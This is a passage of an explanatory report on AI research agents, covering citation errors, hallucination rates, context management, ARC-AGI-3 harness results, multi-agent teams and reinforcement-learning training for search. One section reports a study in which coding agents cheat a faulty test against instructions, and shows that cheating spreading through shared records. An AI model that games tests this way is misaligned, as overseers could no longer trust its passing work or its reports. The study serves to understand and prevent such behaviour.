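In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced citation errors in three open-source systems that divide research among several agents. Some agents search and summarise, others write notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator assembles the report. In NVIDIA's AI-Q, the cited sources supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation, compared with 28.5% in MS-Agent and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit. TrajectoryKit ran on a much smaller model and often attached invented statistics to real sources.

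A grading model traced each unsupported sentence back from the report, comparing what each agent wrote with what that agent had received. In AI-Q, excerpts from a single page were faulty 3.8% of the time. Summaries that combined several pages had errors in 62.0% of sampled sentences, and research notes had errors in 70.8%. The orchestrator had a lower error rate, 30.9%, but it introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. About three in ten errors in the final reports were invented content. The rest were citation faults, such as relying on an uncited note or dropping a source.

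These results suggest giving the orchestrator original excerpts instead of notes. On 50 questions, this raised the share of supported sentences from 64.5% to 69.7%, but each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The tracing is also imperfect, as its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences.

### How often models guess

Whether an agent declines when its evidence runs out depends partly on the model's general readiness to guess. The firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions that models answer from memory. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

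incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly. Because the denominator leaves out correct answers, the rate can be high even when few of a model's answers are wrong. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets nine wrong and declines one. Its rate is 90%. Another gets 40 right, gets 12 wrong and declines 48. Its rate is 20%, even though it gave more wrong answers and has a lower accuracy score, which measures how often a model answers correctly.

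| Model | Hallucination rate, October–November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |

The Gemini figures come from the test's results page. Artificial Analysis gave the figure for Opus 5.5 in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) and the one for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). Such large differences between leading models suggest that how often a model guesses depends heavily on how developers train it, including whether the rewards give any credit for declining to answer. Rates can also change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-6 Astra's predecessor to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, on an earlier version of the test.

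Lookup reduces these errors by supplying facts the model lacks. Suppose a model cannot answer 40 of 100 questions from memory and guesses wrongly on half of them, which makes 20 errors. If search finds sufficient text for 30 of the 40 and the model reads it correctly, only ten unanswerable questions remain, and guessing wrongly on half of those makes five errors. But if related text makes the model less likely to decline, as Joren and colleagues observed, it might guess wrongly on eight of the ten.

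Other errors occur even when the search succeeds, because a page can be false or the model can misuse an accurate one. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, supplying the decisive passage raised accuracy by 57 points for the Qwen3.5 agent and by 26 points for the Nemotron agent. Even with the passage in context, the Nemotron agent answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

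## Working beyond one context window with notes, summaries and several agents

An agent's context window fills up as it works, because each thought, tool call and result normally stays there. If every search adds 4,000 tokens, 50 searches fill a 200,000-token window. The harness then has to remove some text or continue in another window.

Larger windows postpone this problem. In one test, a model must pick out one of eight similar items from a text of 500,000 to 1 million tokens. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model scored 96.3%, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But finding one passage is easier than reasoning over the whole text. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra did worse than its predecessor at long-context reasoning in independent tests by Artificial Analysis.

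### What each remedy loses

Suppose an agent has spent three hours looking for a fault in a company's billing software. At the start, the user told it not to change the database's layout. In the first hour, it updated a date library, which didn't work because an older part of the software needs the old date format. The window is now full. The harness and the agent have several ways to go on:

| Remedy | What the agent can still use | What it can lose |
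|---|---|---|
| Dropping the oldest text | The latest steps, word for word | The user's instruction and the failed fix |
| Compaction (replacing the text with a summary) | An outline of the whole run | Details that seemed minor at the time, such as why the fix failed |
| Written notes | Whatever the agent chose to record | Anything it didn't record |
| Searchable past windows | The full earlier text, on request | Anything it doesn't think to search for |
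| A store that lasts between tasks | Notes from earlier jobs | The circumstances that made a note true |

Compaction does more damage when it happens repeatedly, because each new summary is partly a summary of the last one. If a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each round, it has a 59% chance of surviving five rounds and a 35% chance of surviving ten. Important details probably survive more often, but the model has to guess which ones will matter later. An agent can avoid this repeated loss by keeping notes that it adds to without rewriting.

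OpenAI's coding tool Codex now combines several of these remedies. It used to rely on compaction, which OpenAI says can leave out why a fix failed or how a component behaves. Since September 2026, GPT-6 Astra has also been able to keep notes that carry over from one context window to the next. It can search earlier windows for a requirement or test result that it never wrote down. The feature was experimental at launch, and OpenAI gave no figures for how much it helps.

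Notes and search make up for each other's weaknesses. Like other retrieval, searching old windows can miss the right passage, and an agent with no record of the date library has no reason to search for it. A short note ("updating the date library failed") gives it a reason, and the search can then recover the details the note left out.

A store that lasts between tasks helps only if the agent writes useful notes and reads them at the right time. In a June 2026 Anthropic test using the card game Slay the Spire, letting the model save files improved Claude Fable 5's results three times as much as Claude Opus 4.8's. This is Anthropic's own test on a single game, but it suggests that stronger models benefit more from the same store. Old notes can also mislead. If the company in the billing example later replaces the older part of its software, the note about the date library will discourage the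 agent from trying a fix that would now work.

### The ARC-AGI-3 games

A set of puzzle games provides the clearest evidence of how much context management can matter. ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests how efficiently AI systems learn new skills, launched the set, called ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work them out by trying things, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so factual knowledge is of little use.

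Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them completed. Successful attempts took a median of about eight minutes. ARC Prize published 25 of the games, uses 55 "semi-private" ones to test commercial models, and keeps another 55 for its competition.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each completed level,

level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

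where a is the number of actions the AI system took and h is the median number among the people who completed the level. A system that needs 100 actions where the median person needed 10 gets 1%, and one that needs 20 gets 25%. The cap of 1.15 prevents a lucky shortcut on one level from distorting the total. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A system that matches the human median on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can reason for as long as it likes before each one.

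ARC Prize changed this formula soon after the launch. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) notes that before April 14, the baseline was the second-best person and the cap was 1.0, and that ARC Prize also republished 15 of the games. Scores from before that date are therefore not comparable with later ones. At launch, the best of the leading models scored only 0.5%.

ARC Prize's games quickly fill a context window. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so a harness that keeps 175,000 characters can hold at most 42 frames, and some levels take more moves than that. To work around this limit, a team at Duke University built a harness that let the model run Python code to retrieve information from its own history. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game rose from 0.0% to 97.1%. On another game, which the researchers had not seen when they built the harness, its score stayed at 0.0%.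 ARC Prize concluded that scores from harnesses designed around known games mostly reflect the designers' ingenuity, and decided to test models for its official leaderboard with only a minimal harness.

### Two settings and a threefold gain

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on that leaderboard and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Sol's score puzzled OpenAI because the model had finished much longer commercial games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what OpenAI found in the run records.

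After every action, the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning, the text the model writes before replying. The conversation still contained Sol's past moves and its brief remarks about them, but not the plans behind them, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, including Sol's early moves.

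OpenAI then turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other compacts old messages instead of dropping them. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. It spent less time thinking before each move because it no longer had to reinterpret the game. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. That is well below 100% because the baseline leaves out people who failed to complete a level and the formula heavily penalises extra moves.

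The experiment shows that memory was a large part of Sol's difficulty, but OpenAI did not publish a separate score for each setting, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Sol's score of 38.3% also doesn't show that it was better than Opus 5, which scored 30.2%, because OpenAI used the public games and its own harness, while the leaderboard uses the semi-private games and ARC Prize's harness.

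François Chollet, who designed the games and co-founded ARC Prize, accepted much of OpenAI's argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he accepted general settings that any customer can use, even if they differ between companies, as long as testers report the settings and costs clearly. He still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format.

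### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

ARC Prize applied this policy in September, when it tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward the notes that the model chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

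| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

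Reasoning effort hardly mattered with the Provider Adapter. Astra did far better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort, and every Provider Adapter run cost less than every Standard run. On the game and effort-level combinations that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast.

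The bottom row is a little surprising because, with no reasoning effort, there should be little private reasoning to retain, yet the gap between the harnesses is more than 60 points. Much of the difference may come from how the Provider Adapter keeps the record of the game itself, but ARC Prize did not test the two features separately. Training may also contribute. OpenAI says it trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so Astra has had less training in conditions like those of the Standard harness.

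Astra's notes were good enough for it to get through many of the games without these features. It invented a shorthand for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a planned series of moves. Other entries gave the coordinates of each control or recorded the player's position and direction. ARC Prize had seen other models take notes like these, but Astra's were more precise and packed in more information.

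The human comparison uses the run with maximum effort and the Provider Adapter. Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. But if the run that scored 99.9% covered all 55 semi-private games, it cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

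ARC Prize reports both scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under identical conditions, with each model choosing what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its maker built for it. The human testers had no scratch pad, but they also didn't forget their plans after every move, so the comparison with them doesn't clearly favour the stricter test. Which score better reflects the model's ability depends on whether one counts the provider's memory features as part of the system.

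Mixing the two scores is certainly a mistake. OpenAI put Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8% in its launch table, although it disclosed in a footnote that Astra used a different harness. TNW, which had repeated the comparison, later pointed out that the like-for-like scores are 62.7% and 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement. Some of it could come from practice on similar puzzles, because the format had been public for months. The Decoder raised this possibility about Claude Opus 5, which improved much less on a private set of puzzle games than on ARC-AGI-3. But such practice would not explain why one model's score depends so heavily on the harness.

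Only the version with the Provider Adapter is nearly solved. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100% with the adapter, and that the winner of ARC Prize's own competition, which requires open-source systems that run offline, scored 72.56%.

### Subagents

An agent can also handle more text than fits in its context window by starting other agents. Each subagent works in its own context window and returns only its findings. If five subagents each read 100,000 tokens and send back 1,000, the lead agent's window grows by 5,000 tokens instead of 500,000. However, the lead agent receives only 1% as much text as the subagents read, and each subagent may choose what to return without seeing what the other four found.

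Symbolica AI, another early tester of ARC-AGI-3, built a harness like this. Subagents played the games and sent short summaries to a lead agent that never played. This left the lead agent enough room in its context window to keep track of the overall plan. Like Duke's harness, it solved all three games that were public at the time.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes an influential early example of a multi-agent system for research. A lead agent first wrote a plan and saved it outside its context window, because the harness would cut off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. It then started three to five subagents, which searched in parallel and reported back. The lead agent could start more subagents before writing its report, and a separate agent then added the citations.

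A system with Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal test. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. A single agent slowly searched one company after another and failed, while the subagents divided the companies among themselves.

Delegation worked badly when the instructions were vague. When three subagents were told to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while the other two duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic responded by giving each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. It also had subagents save long results as files and pass on only a reference, so that the lead agent didn't have to retell them. Retelling is risky.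 Hirsch and colleagues traced errors in research reports to the summaries and notes that agents passed to each other.

The 90.2% gain may come partly from using more tokens, so it doesn't show that dividing the work is better in itself. Anthropic says that systems with several agents use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent uses about four times as many. On the web-search test BrowseComp, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. A single agent using a similar number of tokens might have closed part of the gap, although it would have run out of context sooner.

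### Which tasks gain from several agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to separate the two effects by giving single agents and teams the same tools, prompts and total step limit. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team: independent agents whose answers a program simply joined, agents under a coordinator, agents that debated each other, and a hybrid of the last two.

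| Task | Success with one agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software faults | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The last two columns show the change relative to a single agent. In financial analysis, for example, the best team raised success from the single agent's 34.9% to 63.1%. Averaged over all tasks and kinds of team, the change was almost zero.

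The run records suggest why the results differ so much. In financial analysis, one agent can study a company's news, another its official filings and a third its operations, and a coordinator can combine their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent needs three steps to make a wall: look up the recipe, place the stone and craft the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which every agent could already see, to another. Only the third agent did any necessary work. Messages between the agents took up steps that a single agent could have used for the task.

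Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the results, which suggests that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds at about 45% of the tasks. This threshold is only a rough guide. The statistical model explained about 37% of the variation in results that were not used to fit it, although it predicted the best arrangement of agents 87% of the time. Two of the task sets had just 20 tasks each, and the office tasks did not fit the threshold.

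Newer results also go against it. R&D World, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that Claude Mythos 5 answered 88.0% of BrowseComp questions correctly with one agent and 93.3% with several. Claude Opus 4.8 improved from 84.3% to 88.5%. If the teams were also allowed more tokens, as in Anthropic's earlier system, these results don't contradict those of Kim and colleagues. A company that wants the best answer can pay for more agents, whereas Kim and colleagues tested how best to use a fixed budget.

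Token use can rise quickly as a team of agents grows. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents building web applications. Each agent used fewer tokens as the team grew to about eight agents, but beyond that tokens per agent rose as coordination took up more of the work.

Much larger teams can still be useful for some problems. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to find its Navier–Stokes proof, which shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The agents took 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). Mathematics suits large teams unusually well because agents can try many approaches at once and software can check a finished proof in a way it can't check a research report.

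### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that share a record of their work can also pick up bad behaviour from it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass a test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test. In most experiments, the agents could also read a file of their teammates' earlier code, with each submission marked as accepted or rejected.

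Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents may take an "accepted" label as permission, and that a cheat also shows them a method that works when every honest attempt has failed.

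Cheating carried over less to the next task when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, which leave out much of what happened. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same context window, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. With a fresh agent and only notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

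In networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. Over the next few rounds, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30%. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the exact rates may not apply to other work. Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

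Warnings worked best when they came early. When an honest agent warned its teammates about the faulty test while the cheat had no label, 20% of them cheated, compared with 82% when the record had already marked the cheat as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests.

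## Training models to search

Developers can explain how to search in a prompt, but models, especially small ones, often search badly. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error instead. The model attempts a question, a program scores the answer, and training adjusts the model's weights to make successful behaviour more likely.

### One training step of Search-R1

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models this way on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The prompt explained how to write a search and an answer, and told the model that it could search whenever it lacked some knowledge, but gave no advice on what to look for. A training step works like this for each question:

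1. The model generates several trajectories, which differ because it picks its tokens partly at random. Whenever it writes a query, the harness inserts three Wikipedia passages.
2. A program gives each trajectory a reward of 1 if the final answer exactly matches the known answer, and 0 otherwise.
3. The program converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the trajectory did than the others.
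4. Training raises the probability of the tokens the model wrote in trajectories with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one.

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), one of the two algorithms that Jin and colleagues tested, the advantage of trajectory i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

One of their examples asks for the city and state where the singer behind the perfume *Curious* was born. The singer is Britney Spears, and the answer on file is "McComb, Mississippi". Four trajectories might go as follows:

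| What the model does | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for the perfume, then for Spears's birthplace | McComb, Mississippi | 1 | +1.73 |
| Assumes the singer is Beyoncé and doesn't search | Houston | 0 | −0.58 |
| Searches for the perfume, then guesses the birthplace | Kentwood, Louisiana | 0 | −0.58 |
| Makes the same two searches as the first | McComb | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the first advantage is 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73. With two right answers, the advantages would be +1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones. If all four trajectories succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The last row shows a weakness of the method. The model searched well but left out the state, so training makes those good searches less likely.

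The algorithm also limits how far one step can change the model. For each token, it maximises

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A)

where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. A token in a successful trajectory therefore earns nothing more once its probability has risen by 20%.

Training averages this quantity over only the tokens the model wrote. The search engine chose the words in the retrieved passages, so including them would train the model to reproduce or avoid Wikipedia text. The passages stay in the context window, so the model can still learn to use them. Leaving them out of the calculation raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 34.3% to 43.1%.

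### Results against fixed retrieval and prompting

These are the shares of exact answers for the 7-billion-weight model:

| Method | Average of seven tests | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 18.1% | 18.3% | 3.1% |
| Prompted search (IRCoT) | 23.9% | 13.3% | 7.2% |
| Prompted search (Search-o1) | 20.6% | 18.7% | 5.8% |
| Single retrieval | 30.4% | 29.9% | 5.8% |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 27.6% | 24.2% | 8.3% |
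| Search-R1 | 43.1% | 43.3% | 19.6% |

Prompted search did worse on average than a single retrieval, which suggests that a model this small needs training to search repeatedly and do it well. Search-R1 beat both, but the comparison did not include a model trained to answer from a single retrieval, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from better searching and how much from better use of the retrieved text.

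The Search-R1 scores in the table come from the other algorithm, PPO, which judges results with a second trained network instead of a group average. The same model learned faster with GRPO, but its training later became unstable and it averaged 35.0%. GRPO did slightly better than PPO when training started from a version of the model that could already follow instructions, so neither algorithm is clearly better.

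### How Alibaba trained Tongyi DeepResearch

Search-R1 allowed at most four actions per question. Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent from Alibaba, can make up to 128 tool calls. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of training, starting from a model with 30.5 billion weights:

1. Mid-training: the model learns to predict the next token in large amounts of machine-made agent data, including plans, decisions and tool calls.
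2. Imitation: it trains on successful trajectories from other open models.
3. Reinforcement learning: it practises on questions of moderate difficulty, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, without the division by the standard deviation.
4. Merging: the developers average the weights of several versions of the model.

Imitation comes before reinforcement learning because an untrained agent fails nearly every hard question, which leaves every advantage at zero. Li, Zhang and Yin (2025) found in *WebSailor* that just over 2,000 good examples were enough to overcome this. During reinforcement learning, Alibaba's team kept replacing questions that had become too easy. They concluded that good data and a stable environment mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

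In September 2025, Tongyi DeepResearch scored 43.4% on BrowseComp, compared with 51.5% for OpenAI's Deep Research. Tongyi DeepResearch is now well behind newer systems. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports 61.6% for an open agent with only 9 billion weights and 83.4% for the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *SearchArt* (2026) lists 84.4% for GPT-5.5 and 85.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These scores come from different harnesses, so small differences between them mean little.

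Pang and colleagues also measured what each training stage contributed. Their starting model scored 18.3% on BrowseComp. Imitation raised this to 55.5%, but ordinary reinforcement learning then lowered it to 47.0%, because many runs exceeded the context window. Compacting the context during training brought the score back to 55.0%.

The remaining gain came from correcting a side effect of compaction, which splits a run into pieces. If training averages over each piece separately, a token in a 1,000-token piece counts nine times as much as one in a 9,000-token piece. Pang and colleagues multiplied each piece's advantage by its share of the run's length (0.1 and 0.9 in this example) so that every token counted equally. With this and related changes, the agent reached 61.6%, though most of its improvement came from imitation.

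### Building hard questions automatically

Reinforcement learning needs thousands of hard questions with known answers, and writing them by hand is slow. Li and colleagues use software to generate them, starting from the facts. The software picks an obscure item from Wikidata, a public database, and browses the web for related people, places and works. It repeatedly chooses an item at random and adds something connected to it, which builds a dense network of linked facts. It then takes a small part of the network and writes a question whose answer is one of the items.

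Finally, the software obscures the clues, for example by replacing an exact date with "in the early 2010s" or a founder's name with an initial. One question describes a Christian hymn writer who died around the middle of the fifth century, and asks for a scientific record of past environmental conditions that ends in the year the writer died. The answer is a tree-ring chronology covering the years 300 to 450. Human researchers could not solve questions like this within two hours, and OpenAI's o3 needed up to 40 tool calls for some of them.

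Vague clues can fit more than one answer, which would make the reward wrong. Pang and colleagues therefore require that several clues, each fitting many candidates, together leave only one:

C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ = {t}

Here each C is the set of candidates that fit one clue, and t is the intended target. One agent searches for a different target that also fits, while a strong model tries to solve the question from scratch. If a solver finds the answer in too few steps, the software makes the easiest clues vaguer.

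These methods leave several abilities largely untrained. *WebSailor-V2* (2025) acknowledges that obscured clues exercise only some of the skills a web agent needs. Every question has one short answer, so an agent gets little practice at recognising that a question has no answer or describing a disagreement between experts. Pang and colleagues also choose targets that reliable sources document well, and keep only questions that a strong model can solve. Both choices make the rewards more accurate but remove cases where the evidence is poor. Open-ended research is harder to train for, because a program cannot easily check whether a report is good.

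### Which of fifty searches helped

If an agent makes fifty searches and is rewarded only for its final answer, training gives every search the same credit for a correct answer or blame for a wrong one, whether or not that search helped. This is called the credit assignment problem. Three projects from 2026 tried to reduce it by rewarding more than the final answer.

Chen, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Searcher*, trained planning and searching separately. The planner breaks a question into steps and earns a reward for matching a plan written by a person:

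reward = 2 × matched steps / (steps in the model's plan + steps in the human plan)

A three-step plan that contains both steps of a two-step human plan scores 4/5 = 0.8. The part that carries out the plan learns by imitation. Adding planner training to imitation raised the average on four multi-hop tests from 33.6% to 37.6%.

The full system also beat the version of Search-R1 that started from an instruction-following model, which scored 32.4%. The better version of Search-R1 averaged 36.1% on the same tests, which reduces the lead to 1.5 points. *APEX-Searcher* also had training data from three of the four tests, while Search-R1 had it from one.

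Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Search-P1*, reward a run for following either its own plan or a reference plan taken from a stronger model's successful runs. The score for the reference plan is

(steps covered / steps in the plan) × (steps covered / actions taken)

An agent that covers two of three steps in four actions scores 2/3 × 2/4 = 0.33. The second factor, steps covered per action, discourages unnecessary searches. Wrong answers also earn partial credit if they are partly right or the reasoning is sound.

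Xia and colleagues report an average of 47.3%, compared with 39.6% for Search-R1, but the comparison may be unfair. They count any response that contains the right answer as correct, while their Search-R1 figures are identical to scores that Jin and colleagues published using exact matches. Their tests with parts of the method removed are safer evidence. The average fell to 42.0% without the reference plan and to 44.2% without the agent's own plan. When Xia and colleagues gave plan rewards too much weight, plan scores improved but accuracy fell.

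*PrimeSeeker* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the supporting facts when building each question. During training, a model checks which of these facts the agent has established. The agent earns a bonus of 0.1 for each intermediate fact, even if its final answer is wrong. It earns 0.2 for each fact that directly supports the answer, but only if the answer is right. The total bonus cannot exceed 0.5.

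| Test | After imitation | Then rewarding only the answer | Then also rewarding the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 34.3% | 32.8% | 39.2% |
| BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | 40.8% | 47.5% | 42.3% |
| xbench-DeepSearch, May 2025 | 71.6% | 74.0% | 76.0% |
| xbench-DeepSearch, October 2025 | 40.3% | 35.8% | 41.0% |
| GAIA | 58.3% | 56.3% | 62.1% |

Rewarding only the answer raised the average score on the five tests by 0.2 points over imitation, while rewarding the facts as well raised it by 3.1. This is the cleanest of the three comparisons because both versions had the same starting point and the same questions. But reinforcement learning lasted only 64 steps, and the Chinese result goes the other way.

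None of these methods fully solves the problem. *Search-P1* and *PrimeSeeker* distinguish promising failures from hopeless ones, but they add their bonuses to the reward for the whole run, so a useless search gets the same credit as a useful one in the same run. *APEX-Searcher* separates bad plans from bad searches, but it needs human plans to do so. *PrimeSeeker*'s approach is probably the easiest to extend because the software that builds the questions also supplies the facts.

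### Rewards that favour guessing

If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0, the agent never loses reward by guessing. With a 10% chance of being right, answering gives an average reward of 0.1, while declining gives 0. Suppose three of four trajectories decline to answer and the fourth guesses correctly by luck. The guess gets an advantage of +1.73 and each refusal gets −0.58, even if declining was the sensible choice.

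A penalty for wrong answers would change this. If a wrong answer costs w and declining earns 0, answering pays only when the chance p of being right satisfies

p > w / (1 + w)

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the agent should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 3, when it is more than 75% sure. Search-R1 and Tongyi DeepResearch were trained without this penalty. Partial credit for wrong answers, as in *Search-P1*, may encourage guessing even more.

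A reward based only on the final answer also gives a lucky guess the same credit as a verified answer. This could help explain why about a third of Tongyi DeepResearch's correct answers in Ko and colleagues' study were not fully verified, although the study did not test the cause. Stronger models can guess correctly more often. In Pang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of BrowseComp questions correctly without any search, compared with an average of 1.5% for a group of smaller open models. A model with that much knowledge can guess an answer first and search only to confirm it.

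### Whether the skill carries over

Search skills learned in training carry over well to new questions of similar difficulty. Search-R1 was trained on questions from two of its seven tests, and on the other five it beat a model that retrieved documents only once. The skills can also carry over to a new document collection. Xia and colleagues took agents trained on Wikipedia questions and tested them on 1,000 questions about advertising from their company, Tencent. A model that retrieved once answered 60.4% correctly, Search-R1 65.6% and *Search-P1* 86.2%. The advertising data is private, so outsiders cannot check these results.

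Training on easier questions prepares agents poorly for much harder ones. In *CAFE* (2026), training on shorter search tasks raised a 7-billion-weight model's score on BrowseComp-Plus only from 4.4% to 7.7%. Li and colleagues similarly found that earlier open agents, trained on easier questions, scored close to zero on BrowseComp. Their own agents, trained on hard questions, also did well on easier tests. The *CAFE* model's small size may partly explain its low score, but practice on two- or three-step questions does not seem to teach an agent to manage a long search.

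There is some evidence that training for search also improves report writing. In *SearchArt*, this training raised a model's score on DeepResearch Bench, a test of research reports, by 7.85 points. Writing a report requires the agent to organise its findings, but it still gets them by searching the web.

None of these results shows that an agent can use an unfamiliar kind of tool. Alibaba's team added some variety to Tongyi DeepResearch's mid-training with tool calls to many simulated databases, but they list the focus on fixed prompts and a predefined set of tools as a limitation. A more direct test would compare how well the same model uses tools left out of its search training, before and after that training. One such tool could be a company database whose IDs don't match those in the company's documents.

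## How errors build up over long tasks

Training can improve an agent's individual searches, but a long task needs many good steps in a row. Even a small chance of error at each step can make the whole task likely to fail unless the agent finds and fixes its mistakes.

### The compounding formula

Suppose a task has n steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds with probability p whatever happened before. Then

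P(success) = pⁿ

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps before success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 693 |

The last column uses a formula from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The number of steps H that a model can complete with probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

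Sinha and colleagues point out that small improvements in accuracy per step therefore matter more than they seem to. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9%, for example, makes tasks ten times as long feasible.

The formula assumes that a single mistake ruins the task. Suppose instead that the agent notices and repairs a share r of its mistakes, but also spoils a correct step with probability f by "repairing" it. Then

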